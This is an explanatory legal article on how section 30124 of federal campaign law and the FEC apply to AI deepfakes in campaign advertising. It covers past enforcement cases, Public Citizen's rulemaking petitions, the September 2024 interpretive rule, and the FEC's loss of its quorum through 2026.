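# The US Federal Election Commission and AI deepfakes in campaign advertising

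## The federal law against fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to act on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. The question was whether a law that Congress passed in 1976 already forbids a candidate to publish a deepfake of an opponent. That law, section 30124 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, bans "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", which means falsely claiming to speak or act for a candidate or party. It does not ban false statements about a candidate. A candidate who sends out a fake video as if it came from the opponent therefore risks violating the law, but probably does not if they run the same video in an ad under their own name.

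### The FEC and its tools

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The President nominates its six commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. *Federal Election Commission* (2023), by the congressional researcher R. Sam Garrett, explains that at least four commissioners must agree before the agency can make a rule, issue an advisory opinion or take enforcement action. When the seats are split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, either party can block any of these actions. With fewer than four commissioners, the FEC lacks a quorum and can take none of them, as happened again in 2025.

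A regulation binds everyone whom the statute covers, and the FEC adopts one only after taking public comment. An advisory opinion is narrower and answers someone who asks whether a planned activity is lawful. Enforcement deals with past conduct and usually starts with a complaint. Anyone may file one, though FEC instructions require the complainant to sign it, swear to it and have it notarized. The agency's lawyers study the complaint, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. A yes vote opens an investigation but does not decide whether anyone broke the law. If the evidence supports the allegation, the commissioners vote on "probable cause" and then try to negotiate a settlement, called a conciliation agreement. If that fails, they can sue, and a federal judge can impose a civil penalty. The FEC may also refer knowing and willful violations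 to the Justice Department, as Allen Dickerson, then its chairman, noted in a letter to a lawyer in one case.

Enforcement is slow. In *FEC v. Novacek*, a case about fake Republican fundraising, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas set out the timeline in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010). The FEC received the complaint in June 2004, held its "reason to believe" vote in January 2005 and held its probable cause vote in October 2008. The court ruled in April 2010, more than five years after the election at issue.

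### What section 30124 forbids

Section 30124 contains two bans. Subsection (a), the original 1976 ban, applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. Under the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), such a person may not "fraudulently misrepresent himself", or a committee or organization under his control, as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party. The misrepresentation must be "on a matter which is damaging to" that candidate or party. Subsection (a) also bans knowingly joining a scheme to do this.

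The word "himself" in the statute limits the ban to lies about who is speaking. The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.16, adds no guidance because it "essentially mirrors the statutory text", according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024).

When the Federal Election Commission (FEC) adopted the regulation, it published a more detailed explanation, *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002). Its example of a violation is a candidate who distributes letters containing statements damaging to an opponent and falsely attributes them to the opponent. The example would fit an unsigned deepfake very well if the letters were a video. The FEC also explains that "damaging" "includes" communications intended to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate or party. It presumes harm from the nature of the communication, so nobody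 has to prove a financial loss, and it doesn't matter whether the victim wins.

When the Federal Election Commission turned down Public Citizen's petition in 2024, its notice quoted the 2002 explanation with "means" in place of "includes", treating vote suppression as the full definition of damage rather than an example of it. The change may matter little, since almost any fake statement meant to hurt a candidate is also meant to reduce the candidate's votes. But a campaign under investigation could use the newer wording to argue that only messages aimed at keeping supporters at home count, which the 2002 text does not support.

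In its 2002 explanation, the FEC distinguished "fraudulently" in section 30124 from common-law fraud, the judge-made law under which a victim sues a liar for losses. Citing *Neder v. United States*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision on schemes to defraud, the FEC took the position that it need not prove that anyone reasonably relied on the lie. It must still prove intent to deceive, which is the deciding issue in most of the cases.

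Subsection (b), added in 2002, prohibits anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party "for the purpose of soliciting contributions or donations". The FEC had asked for this change in its annual reports for 1997 through 2000 because it could not act against people outside a campaign who raised money in a candidate's name. Congress made the change but left the substance of subsection (a) alone. Section 30124 therefore prohibits outsiders from impersonating a candidate to raise money, but not to mislead voters.

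### The old cases

In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* (2024), the FEC's Republican chairman defended his vote against a rule on AI. He concluded from the agency's record that a campaign may generally distort or even fabricate an opponent's words, so long as a proper disclaimer (the "paid for by" statement on an ad) identifies the source. The case files mostly support him, but they are less clear-cut than his summary.

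Among the complaints brought under this law, the closest to a deepfake case concerned a postcard. In October 1992, voters in Idaho received a card with a picture of a white limousine outside the Capitol. On the back was a cheerful first-person note about spending taxpayers' money and taking cash from special interests, signed in large type "Congressman Larry LaRocco". LaRocco had not written it. The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the party's campaign arm for the House, sent the card with the authority of LaRocco's opponent, Rachel Gilbert. The card included a disclaimer, printed upside down in tiny type. In its complaint, LaRocco for Congress (1992) called the card "a fabrication and forgery".

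The commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe anyone had violated the ban on misrepresentation. In their legal analysis, they accepted that the respondents "represent themselves as their opponents". But they reasoned that fraud requires an intent to deceive, and that people who print their own name on a card intend "to expose themselves as the source". The NRCC's return address and postage mark also indicated this intent. Later accounts of the case, including Cooksey's, stress that the card was satire. In the case file, the NRCC makes that argument, while the FEC bases its reasoning on the disclosure of the source.

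Although the upside-down disclaimer had helped to defeat the fraud charge, the commissioners voted 4–2 the same day that it violated the disclaimer rule because it was hard to read. They admonished the NRCC and closed the case.

A 1986 case involved something close to doctored media. Thomas Foglietta's committee ran ads that altered an opponent's financial disclosure reports and made unsubstantiated attacks, according to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* in a later matter. The ads carried a disclaimer, and the commissioners found no reason to believe the committee had violated the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation.

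The later matter, in which a disclaimer failed, concerned a letter that voters in Orange County, California, received in August 2000 on the stationery of the "Orange County Democrats". Its three signers said they were "shocked and outraged" that their Democratic congresswoman, Loretta Sanchez, had planned a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion, and in a postscript they recommended looking at her Republican opponent, Gloria Matta Tuchman. FEC staff could find no registered organization called Orange County Democrats. Tuchman's campaign had paid for the mailing, and the only sign of this was a line of small type on the back flap of the envelope.

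The agency's lawyers wanted to clear the campaign. Citing the LaRocco and Foglietta cases, they argued that a disclaimer negates the intent to deceive. They also thought that the letter needed no disclaimer in the first place, since it never expressly urged a vote for or against anyone. The commissioners disagreed about the fraud. The Federal Election Commission's *Certification for MUR 5089* (2004) shows a 4–2 vote to find reason to believe, with Commissioners Mason and Smith dissenting. (MUR stands for "Matter Under Review", the FEC's term for an enforcement case.)

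In *Statement of Reasons*, the majority of four (Weintraub, McDonald and colleagues) accepted that a disclaimer usually settles the matter, but only if it is "effective". One that a typical reader would overlook does not count. They distinguished the LaRocco postcard because it was clearly satirical, placed its disclaimer directly under the text and gave the true sender in the return address. The return address looks like the strongest of those reasons, because readers check it to see who is writing, and the one on the Tuchman envelope carried a false name.

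Cooksey cites this as a case in which the FEC "proceeded with enforcement", but nobody paid a penalty, and the FEC never made a final finding that the campaign had broken the law. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #5089 Matta Tuchman for Congress* records a 6–0 vote to take no further action. Weintraub and colleagues called such violations "amongst the most egregious transgressions of our Act" but then closed the file. The case was old, the people involved had apparently left federal politics, and some of them might have believed that any disclaimer would protect them.

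In 1998, during Republican Charles Ball's challenge to Representative Ellen Tauscher in California, voters received a mailing from an "East Bay Democratic Committee." Lawyers for the Federal Election Commission (FEC) reported that the FBI had tried and failed to find out who was responsible. The FEC ran its own investigation and reached a conciliation agreement with Adrian Plesha in 2004. It cited the agreement in its *Novacek* court papers (Federal Election Commission, 2010).

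Cooksey supports his summary with the case that fits it worst. In 2012 the campaign of Doug LaMalfa, a Republican running for Congress in northern California, put up a website attacking a rival, Sam Aanestad. The FEC found no violation because, in the analysis Cooksey quotes, the site "would have had to misrepresent that its source was Aanestad" to break the law, and it did not. But the Lassen County Times (2012) reported that the campaign had falsely attributed the site to another candidate in the race, and News & Review's *Web of deceit* gives the original attribution as "Free Thinkers for D'Acquisto".

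Subsection (a) applies only when the candidate being impersonated is also the one the message damages. That requirement protected the LaMalfa campaign, whose site used one rival's name to attack another. A proper disclaimer played no part. The same reasoning would protect a deepfake in which candidate A appears to denounce candidate B, at least if the only harm is to B.

### Impersonation to raise money

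The FEC has won in court under subsection (b) against Jody Novacek, a telemarketer who set up a "Republican Victory Committee" in 2004 and hired call centers to raise money for it. Her scripts mentioned President Bush's agenda and beating the Democrats, and her follow-up letters thanked donors for supporting "the Republican Party". The first round of calls raised roughly $50,000. After the Republican National Committee ordered her to stop, she raised more than $10,000 in a second round. None of the money went to any candidate. Nearly a hundred of the checks named the party, its national committee or the Bush campaign as the intended recipient.

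Novacek argued that the national committee "does not own the term 'Republican Party'". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas called that position unsupportable, and the defendants had to pay a civil penalty of $47,414.15, according to the Federal Election Commission's *FEC v. Novacek*. The court held that a representation can be fraudulent without containing an express lie if it was "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension". That test could be useful against a deepfake because it depends on the overall impression a message creates, but the court applied it only to fundraising.

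*United States v. Prall*, a 2019 decision from another federal court in Texas, shows the limit of subsection (b). In the passage Cooksey quotes, the court held that section 30124 covers only "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", not fraudulent solicitation in general. The section does not cover a fundraiser who lies about how he will spend the money but not about whom he represents.

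Subsection (b) covers outside groups when they ask for money. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* on a group called Cal Voters for Honest Government addresses a complaint that someone had solicited funds in the name of a politician, Joe Baca, without his permission. In 2019, the agency found reason to believe that a violation had occurred. The commissioners later split 3–3 on a staff proposal to drop the matter with an admonishment, according to the agency's *MUR #6828 Cal Voters for Honest Government*.

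### Two gaps

One large gap in section 30124 concerns who made the deepfake. Super PACs, nonprofits and private individuals spend heavily on elections, but subsection (a) does not apply to them unless they act as a candidate's agents. On the eve of the vote, such a group could release a fake recording of a candidate quitting the race without violating section 30124, provided it asked for no money.

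The other gap in the law is false content from a source that identifies itself honestly. Since 2002, federal law has required candidates to identify themselves in their television ads with a statement they deliver personally. A campaign that complies has a strong defense against a charge under (a), whatever else the ad contains. Viewers learn who paid for the footage, but not whether it is real. Cooksey considers such ads closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. Public Citizen replies that anyone who fakes an opponent's voice misrepresents himself as speaking for that opponent, but the 6–0 vote on the LaRocco postcard makes that reading hard to defend.

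A complaint against a deepfake that carries a disclaimer might still succeed, because the Tuchman majority required a disclaimer to be effective for a typical reader. A line of small type under a convincing video might fail that test, particularly if viewers take the clip for genuine footage of the opponent. As of September 2024, when Cooksey wrote, the FEC had considered no enforcement cases involving AI.

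## Public Citizen's petition and how the commissioners divided

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC twice. In June 2023 the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines over whether to ask for public comment on the first petition. They took comments on the second, and in September 2024 they declined to write a rule, this time without dividing along party lines. Two Republicans and two Democrats drafted the compromise that ended the matter, and only Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, pressed for a rule.

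### A deadlock and a second try

When the FEC receives a petition for rulemaking, it normally publishes a notice asking the public whether it should start writing a rule. Publishing the notice takes four votes. Public Citizen filed its first petition on May 16, 2023, asking the agency to state, in a regulation or in guidance, that section 30124 applies to deliberately deceptive AI ads. In *REG 2023-01 (Use of AI in Campaign Ads)*, the agency's lawyers (Stevenson, Stipanovic and colleagues, 2023) reported that the petition met the formal requirements and supplied a draft notice. They deferred the merits until after the comment period, as the agency usually does.

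On June 22 the three Republicans (Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor) voted against publishing the notice, and the three Democrats (Weintraub, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard) voted for it, according to The Hill's *How an FEC deadlock is deterring a push to regulate AI*. Dickerson said the FEC had no jurisdiction over a campaign's deceptions unless the campaign pretended to act for another candidate or party. He had supported asking Congress for wider powers. Weintraub answered that comments often address jurisdiction, according to Gersony (2023), *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*. Democrats also pointed out that the agency rarely refuses comments, according to Evers-Hillstrom, *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*.

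Lindenbaum, the Democrat who chaired the FEC that year, joined her party in the party-line vote to publish the notice but said she was "skeptical" that the agency had authority over AI, according to Inside Political Law, a blog by the law firm Covington. A rule needed four votes, so Public Citizen had to persuade her and at least one Republican.

Public Citizen filed a revised petition on July 13, which it said was written to answer the FEC's stated reasons for declining the first one. This time the group named the regulation it wanted to amend, 11 CFR 110.16(a), and argued directly that the FEC had the authority to act. It reasoned that a candidate who puts false words in an opponent's mouth is fraudulently speaking "for" that opponent.

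On August 10, all six commissioners voted to seek comment (Allen, 2023, *Certification*), but they still disagreed on the merits. Dickerson voted yes but repeated that the issue belonged to Congress and warned of "serious First Amendment concerns".

### The rule that Public Citizen requested

Under the proposed text, the law's restrictions and penalties would apply if a candidate or a candidate's agent used "deliberately false AI-generated content" in campaign ads or other communications to "fraudulently misrepresent" other candidates or parties. The rule would exempt any communication that carried a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that AI had generated the content and that it did not represent real events.

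A campaign could therefore have kept publishing fake video of an opponent as long as it labeled the video as fake. The usual "paid for by" disclaimer would not have been enough. Public Citizen conceded that the rule would not cover super PACs or other outside groups, but thought it worthwhile because many of the deepfakes in the 2024 campaign up to then had come from candidates and their agents.

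Public Citizen called its proposal a clarification, but the proposed rule would forbid a candidate to misrepresent other candidates, whereas Section 30124 forbids a candidate to misrepresent himself as speaking for someone else. The proposed wording would cover more fake videos, because almost every fake video of an opponent misrepresents the opponent, while only some hide who made them.

### Trump, Fauci and the 2,000 comments

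The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. The Democratic National Committee endorsed the petition, as Carr (2024), a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, noted in a statement on AI in political ads. The Republican National Committee (RNC) opposed it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, supported a rule and wanted it to also cover outsiders who use fake candidates to raise money.

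Several commenters argued over a video that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released in June 2023. It contained fake, AI-generated images of Donald Trump, DeSantis's rival for the Republican nomination, embracing Anthony Fauci, Trump's former medical adviser, whom many Republicans had come to criticize. Because a federal candidate's campaign released the images, nobody could object that subsection (a) didn't apply for lack of a candidate.

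Public Citizen (2023) cited the images as an example of what the FEC should stop, because a campaign had shown a rival doing something he never did. The RNC replied that the law bans impersonation, not deception in general. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the RNC argued that the images were lawful under section 30124 as long as DeSantis's campaign did not pose as Trump's or claim to act for it.

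The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, focused on the word "damaging". The images contain no words attacking Trump, and a viewer must know who Fauci is and what Republican primary voters think of him to see the harm. The group's comment, *REG 2023-02* (2024), argued that a rule on political speech cannot constitutionally depend on such context.

The RNC's reading fits the FEC's past decisions best, since the FEC cleared the LaRocco postcard on reasoning that would also protect a campaign that openly publishes fake images as its own. The Institute's argument is less convincing here because few people could have doubted why DeSantis's campaign showed Republican voters a picture of Trump hugging Fauci.

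### Did the FEC have the authority?

Public Citizen argued that the law already covered deceptive deepfakes because they met all four conditions of a test that Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, had published in a 2018 policy statement. Goodman read section 30124 narrowly. His test required a lie about the speaker's identity, the lack of an adequate disclosure, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive.

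Disclosure was the difficult issue, since campaigns usually put their names on their ads. Public Citizen asked the commissioners to imagine a leaflet in which candidate Jones claims that candidate Smith thinks the sun revolves around the earth. Readers know the claim comes from Jones, and Smith can correct it. If Jones instead posts a deepfake of Smith saying so, viewers can't tell from Jones's name on the post that Smith never spoke the words. Goodman had accepted that the content of a message can cancel out an otherwise adequate disclosure, and Public Citizen said that deepfakes do this.

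The argument uses "speaker" in two senses. Smith appears to be speaking in the video, but Jones publishes it and says so. The statute concerns whether Jones passes himself off as acting for Smith. The Tuchman case gives Public Citizen only limited support, because readers of that letter were likely to mistake who had sent it. Viewers of Jones's post would know who posted it and be wrong only about whether the footage was real.

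Opponents said that this second kind of deception was a matter for defamation law. The Institute for Free Speech observed that candidates respond to false ads by suing or by sending cease-and-desist letters to the sponsor and the stations, not by going to the FEC. Public Citizen had attached two statements by commissioners to its revised petition to prove that the FEC had already recognized its authority, but the Institute pointed out that both concerned subsection (b), the ban on impersonation for fundraising. Public Citizen responded to the defamation argument by saying that its rule would not require the FEC to judge whether claims about an opponent were true, only whether a campaign had fabricated the opponent's words or actions to trick voters.

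Cooksey also cited bills introduced in Congress to regulate deceptive AI ads as evidence that the FEC lacked the power to do so. The bills are weak evidence, because two of them would bind any person, while Public Citizen claimed that the FEC had authority only over candidates and their agents. Even if Public Citizen were right about candidates, Congress would have to legislate to reach everyone else.

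### Free speech and parody

Cooksey also argued that the rule would probably fail in court. Because it would restrict political speech based on its content, judges would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He thought the rule was not narrowly tailored because less restrictive alternatives existed, and he cited a Supreme Court opinion that describes disclosure as one. But the requested rule already exempted campaigns that disclosed that their content was fake. Cooksey quoted this exemption at the start of his statement but did not mention it in his constitutional argument.

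Public Citizen's main reply was that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. It accepted that the Constitution protects many political lies, because opponents can expose them. But it argued that a deepfake is harder to answer, since the victim can only issue a denial that sounds self-interested, which viewers must weigh against what they think they saw and heard. This is a good reason to treat deepfakes differently from ordinary lies, but a court would still have to agree that an openly sponsored deepfake is fraud.

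The Institute for Free Speech thought that "damaging" would be too vague a standard once the FEC applied it beyond impersonation. It cited robocalls from January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The national party had not sanctioned that primary and Biden was not on the ballot, so the Institute asked how the FEC could tell whether the calls damaged him. The question is fairly easy to answer under the FEC's 2002 explanation, which counts messages intended to suppress a candidate's votes as damaging. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign, so urging people not to vote could suppress votes for him.

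The Institute's doubts about parody are better supported. Public Citizen said its rule would not cover parody, because parodists do not intend to deceive, and it recommended state laws in California and Washington as models. But the commissioners had found parody difficult to identify. When the musician Kid Rock distributed materials for a supposed Senate campaign, he said they were a parody to promote his concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the case, while the agency's lawyers and one commissioner treated the materials as a serious campaign. In another case, the commissioners split 3–3 over two political committees whose names formed the acronyms "ASS PAC" and "TROLL", then voted 4–2 to dismiss it.

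Labels would avoid some of these disputes, but the Institute expected many speakers to refuse them because a label would spoil the message. Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's executive vice president, told the Associated Press (2023) that the RNC had disclosed its use of AI in one of its ads, but in small print that many viewers missed. She said the FEC could set guidelines for where and how long such labels should appear.

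The FEC declined to write a rule, but it will still have to distinguish parody from deception if someone files a complaint about a satirical deepfake. Section 30124 already requires the commissioners to decide whether a campaign meant to deceive.

### Expertise and evidence

Cooksey considered the FEC unqualified to regulate AI. The agency had no technical AI experts, and he wrote that it had little evidence to work from because campaigns had made only limited use of the technology. He feared that a clumsy rule would burden small campaigns, for which AI could make advertising affordable. He also pointed to watermarking and other voluntary efforts by technology companies.

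He also argued that doctored media were nothing new, citing a composite photograph that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated in 1950. It seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party. The example is odd for his purpose, because people quickly recognized the picture as a fake and Tydings lost his seat anyway.

Some of Cooksey's evidence was out of date. He quoted Public Citizen's acknowledgment in the petition that careful viewers could still spot flaws in deepfakes, but the group had written that in July 2023, fourteen months earlier. By October 2023 it was telling the FEC that the general public could no longer tell many fake images and audio clips from real ones, and that the same would soon be true of video. On voluntary efforts, Robert Weissman, the group's president and later co-president, said in a Public Citizen statement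 that a deepfake Elon Musk had posted was a sign that platforms could not police themselves.

Weintraub replied to the argument about expertise in a statement in September 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, she said the FEC could have used a rulemaking to explain how it identifies fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. These are questions about section 30124, a statute the FEC has enforced for decades, and answering them takes no special knowledge of how AI works.

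### From refusal to compromise

The comment period closed in October 2023, and months passed without a decision. Cooksey, by then chairman, told *The Washington Post* that the FEC would resolve the matter by "early summer". Weissman complained in Public Citizen's *FEC’s ‘Summer’ Deadline on Deepfakes Rule Threatens Democracy* that a decision then would probably be too late for a rule to take effect before the 2024 election.

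On August 8, 2024, the three Republican commissioners proposed denying Public Citizen's petition. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, wrote that "first, and most significantly", the FEC lacked the statutory authority to adopt the requested rule. They also cited the agency's lack of expertise and the scarcity of evidence that AI had done significant harm in federal campaigns. Cooksey told Axios (2024) that he knew he would win the vote, scheduled for August 15. Weintraub told Axios that the FEC's authority was limited "but it's not nonexistent", and that it should go ahead with a rulemaking. The Republicans were one vote short of the four they needed, and the commissioners postponed the discussion.

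On September 10 two of the three Republicans, Dickerson and Trainor, joined two Democrats, Broussard and Lindenbaum, in making a different proposal. *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) proposed an interpretive rule, a non-binding statement that section 30124 applies whatever technology a person uses. A new draft of the notification of disposition, the notice announcing the refusal, had the same date.

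In the published notice, the FEC reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI, so the agency would apply it case by case. The FEC dropped the earlier claim that it lacked authority, and it did not rely on a lack of expertise, a shortage of evidence or the First Amendment. The narrower reasoning probably made the deal possible, because Democrats could vote for it without agreeing that the FEC lacked authority, and Republicans still avoided a new regulation. It also lets a future commission open a rulemaking without first reversing an official finding that it has no authority.

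Cooksey restored the missing reasons in his concurring statement and called each one sufficient to reject the petition. The FEC did not adopt those reasons.

### The votes of September 19, 2024

The FEC approved both documents at its September 19 meeting, but its press release (FEC, 2024) gives no vote tallies. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024), an article for an association of political consultants, reports a 5–1 vote on each. Torchinsky and Roberts are lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, which had filed comments questioning the FEC's authority. The Conference Board's *FEC Interpretive Rule on AI in Political Ads* (2024) also gives 5–1 for the compromise. The dissenter was almost certainly Weintraub, since four of her colleagues had sponsored the compromise and Cooksey wrote that he supported the refusal.

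Torchinsky and Roberts describe an earlier vote at the same meeting, in which the FEC refused, by 3 to 1 with two abstentions, to start a rulemaking. They do not say how each commissioner voted or quote the motion. The count would fit a motion to open a rulemaking, with Weintraub in favor, the three Republicans against and the other two Democrats abstaining. If so, Public Citizen had lost support among the Democrats since June 2023, when all three voted to take comments.

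*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) defended the compromise as a small, bipartisan step that gave campaigns clarity before the election. The two commissioners hoped Congress would do more. They also doubted that labeling requirements could stop the worst offenders, because a "rogue actor" trying to influence an election would ignore them. But they acknowledged that candidates' campaigns, the only ones Public Citizen had asked the FEC to regulate, would be more likely to comply.

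In her separate statement, Weintraub acknowledged the limits of the statute but blamed the outcome partly on delay. She argued that the FEC could have issued a rule before the November election if it had moved faster.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the result, saying the interpretive rule confirmed that the ban applies to deceptive AI-generated campaign ads, a clarification it had asked for. Public Citizen had wanted the same clarification but did not believe it had received it, because the FEC had not decided whether a fake video of an opponent is in itself a fraudulent misrepresentation. In Public Citizen's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman said that the agency had "punted on a simple request". According to Common Dreams, he also called the word "compromise" a "misnomer" and said the FEC's position was "compromised".

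## What the interpretive rule does, and enforcement since 2024

The FEC's interpretive rule, which took effect on September 26, 2024, establishes that using AI does not exempt anyone from section 30124. As Weissman pointed out, the FEC left open the main question of whether a fake video of an opponent is in itself a fraudulent misrepresentation. The commissioners could have answered that in a later case, but the FEC lost its quorum on May 1, 2025. It still had no quorum when campaigns and outside groups spent more than $100 million on AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms.

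### The text and its force

The interpretive rule fills less than a page of the Federal Register, and most of it restates the two bans in section 30124. The FEC adds that the statute is "technology neutral", so it covers fraud committed with AI-assisted media as well as with forged signatures or physically altered documents. According to the FEC, the legal question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party.

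On this view a deepfake is a tool that, if anonymous, can deceive viewers about who is behind it, as a forged signature deceives readers about who wrote a letter. The harder case is a video that names its sponsor, where Public Citizen and Cooksey had read the statute in opposite ways. The FEC's wording fits Cooksey's reading better because it concerns how the person behind the ad presents himself, but the agency did not choose between the two.

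The FEC's question also omits some of what the agency would have to prove. In a case against a candidate under subsection (a), the agency would still have to show that the message was damaging, and under subsection (b), that the message's purpose was to raise money.

The FEC settled that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI-generated communications that meet its definition. Even the petition's opponents accepted this, and Cooksey wrote in his concurrence that the law already prohibited such communications. The rule is still useful against a campaign that claims a law from 1976 about "speaking or writing" cannot apply to a synthetic voice. But the FEC gave no examples of AI ads that would break the law, and it did not explain how prominent a disclaimer must be or how it would recognize a parody.

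The rule has little legal force. The FEC described it as "the general course of action that the Commission intends to follow" and said it binds neither the agency nor the public and creates no rights or duties. Nobody can be fined for violating the rule itself, only for violating the statute. Future commissioners can take a different view without first asking for public comment. Torchinsky and Roberts told political consultants that the document is not an official agency action, but the FEC claims only that it is not the kind of action that requires advance notice and comment.

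A few days after the vote, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) reported that discussion at the meeting suggested most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to make broader rules on AI. The official notice does not include that view, but the view may still influence how commissioners vote on complaints about deepfakes.

### Four hypothetical ads

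Suppose Jones and Smith are running against each other for Congress. Jones's campaign uses a clone of Smith's voice to phone Smith's supporters and tell them Smith has quit the race. Nothing in the call identifies Jones. The call violates subsection (a) if the FEC can prove that Jones's campaign made it and meant to deceive. It is a spoken version of the forged letters in the FEC's 2002 explanation, and it is damaging because it is meant to cost Smith votes. The law is settled, although the FEC has yet to apply it to a cloned voice. Finding the caller could be harder than showing that the call is illegal, as the FBI's failure to trace the East Bay mailing suggests.

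Suppose that Jones runs a realistic fake video of Smith promising to abolish Social Security, with a correct and readable "paid for by Jones for Congress" disclaimer. The video is probably legal under section 30124, but this is inferred from old cases about printed material. The commissioners cleared the LaRocco postcard and the Foglietta ads largely because the sponsors had identified themselves. Goodman, in a passage that Cooksey quotes, wrote that a proper disclaimer creates "a strong presumption against finding misrepresentation". Four commissioners might still decide that a convincing fake video outweighs the disclaimer. Court decisions offer little guidance, because the two that Cooksey cites, *Novacek* and *Prall*, both concern fundraising.

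If a super PAC with no ties to Jones runs the same video, subsection (a) clearly does not apply, even if the video deceives viewers. The statute covers only candidates and their employees and agents, and Cooksey cites FEC case analyses from 2007 and 2012 that treat it that way. Subsection (a) could apply if the super PAC were acting as Jones's agent. Leaving off the disclaimer would not bring the group under subsection (a), though it could violate the separate disclaimer rules. Those rules appear to cover ads made with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they do not require sponsors to disclose the use of AI.

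Finally, suppose a stranger clones Smith's voice and calls Smith's supporters to ask for donations. Subsection (b) applies to everyone, and the FEC does not have to show that the call damaged Smith. If the caller means to make donors believe that Smith is asking, the call is illegal, and under *Novacek*, a misleading overall impression is enough even without an explicit lie. The law is less settled if the caller announces that the voice is a simulation and names the group collecting the money, but that disclosure would probably defeat a charge of fraud, for the same reason that disclaimers have protected candidates. If Smith had approved the clone, the caller would not be misrepresenting whom they work for.

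### How the FEC lost its quorum

All six seats were filled when the FEC adopted the interpretive rule. Cooksey resigned in early 2025, and President Trump fired Weintraub, which left four commissioners, the minimum for a quorum. Dickerson resigned on April 30, 2025, when his term expired, and Trainor left on October 3 to run for Congress in Texas. Only Broussard and Lindenbaum, both Democrats, remained. The last two dates come from a court filing, the FEC's *Defendant Federal Election Commission’s Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

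The FEC kept operating without a quorum. On the first anniversary of losing it, Broussard (2026) explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard* that staff were still reviewing campaign finance reports and accepting complaints. Lawyers were still recommending whether the FEC should find reason to believe that someone had broken the law, but nobody could act on their recommendations. The FEC could not resolve enforcement cases, make rules, issue advisory opinions or litigate most lawsuits. A campaign that wanted to know in advance whether its deepfake was legal therefore could not get an official answer.

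When Julie Seegers sued the FEC for failing to act on her complaint, the agency's lawyers told the court that they had no authority to argue the merits, because authorizing a defense takes four votes.

Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December 2026 the backlog had passed 300 enforcement matters, roughly a third of which were approaching the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties. A complaint about a 2026 deepfake would not reach that limit until 2031, but it would join a long line of older cases at an agency that has also lost many experienced employees.

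Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate did little with the nominations during the midterm campaign. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of December 7 on a list of more than 100 nominees. With 53 seats, Republicans had enough votes to confirm the pair, and they had reason to hurry because they were about to lose their majority.

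Confirmation would give the FEC four commissioners, two from each party. Major decisions take four votes, so all four would have to agree before the agency could open an investigation. A single commissioner who shared Cooksey's view of disclaimers could block a case against a candidate who had put their name on a deepfake.

### Complaints and a letter from Congress

No complaint or FEC decision that applies section 30124 to AI content appears to be public. This is weak evidence that nobody has complained, because the FEC releases files only after it closes a case, and it has been unable to close cases since it lost its quorum.

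In one dispute that did become public, a June 2026 complaint alleged that Michigan Values PAC had used AI in an ad without the required disclosure, according to News From The States' *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026). The ad attacked Bridget Brink, a former ambassador running for the U.S. House. Federal campaign law does not require AI disclosure, so the complaint presumably relied on state law. Section 30124(a) would not have helped Brink unless the PAC was acting as a rival candidate's agent.

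On July 7, 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the FEC, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency to coordinate against AI threats to the midterms. In their letter, published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), they worried mainly that chatbots give voters inaccurate or politically biased answers. They asked the agencies to develop ways to monitor such threats and to learn more about AI companies' safeguards. They did not mention deepfake ads or section 30124.

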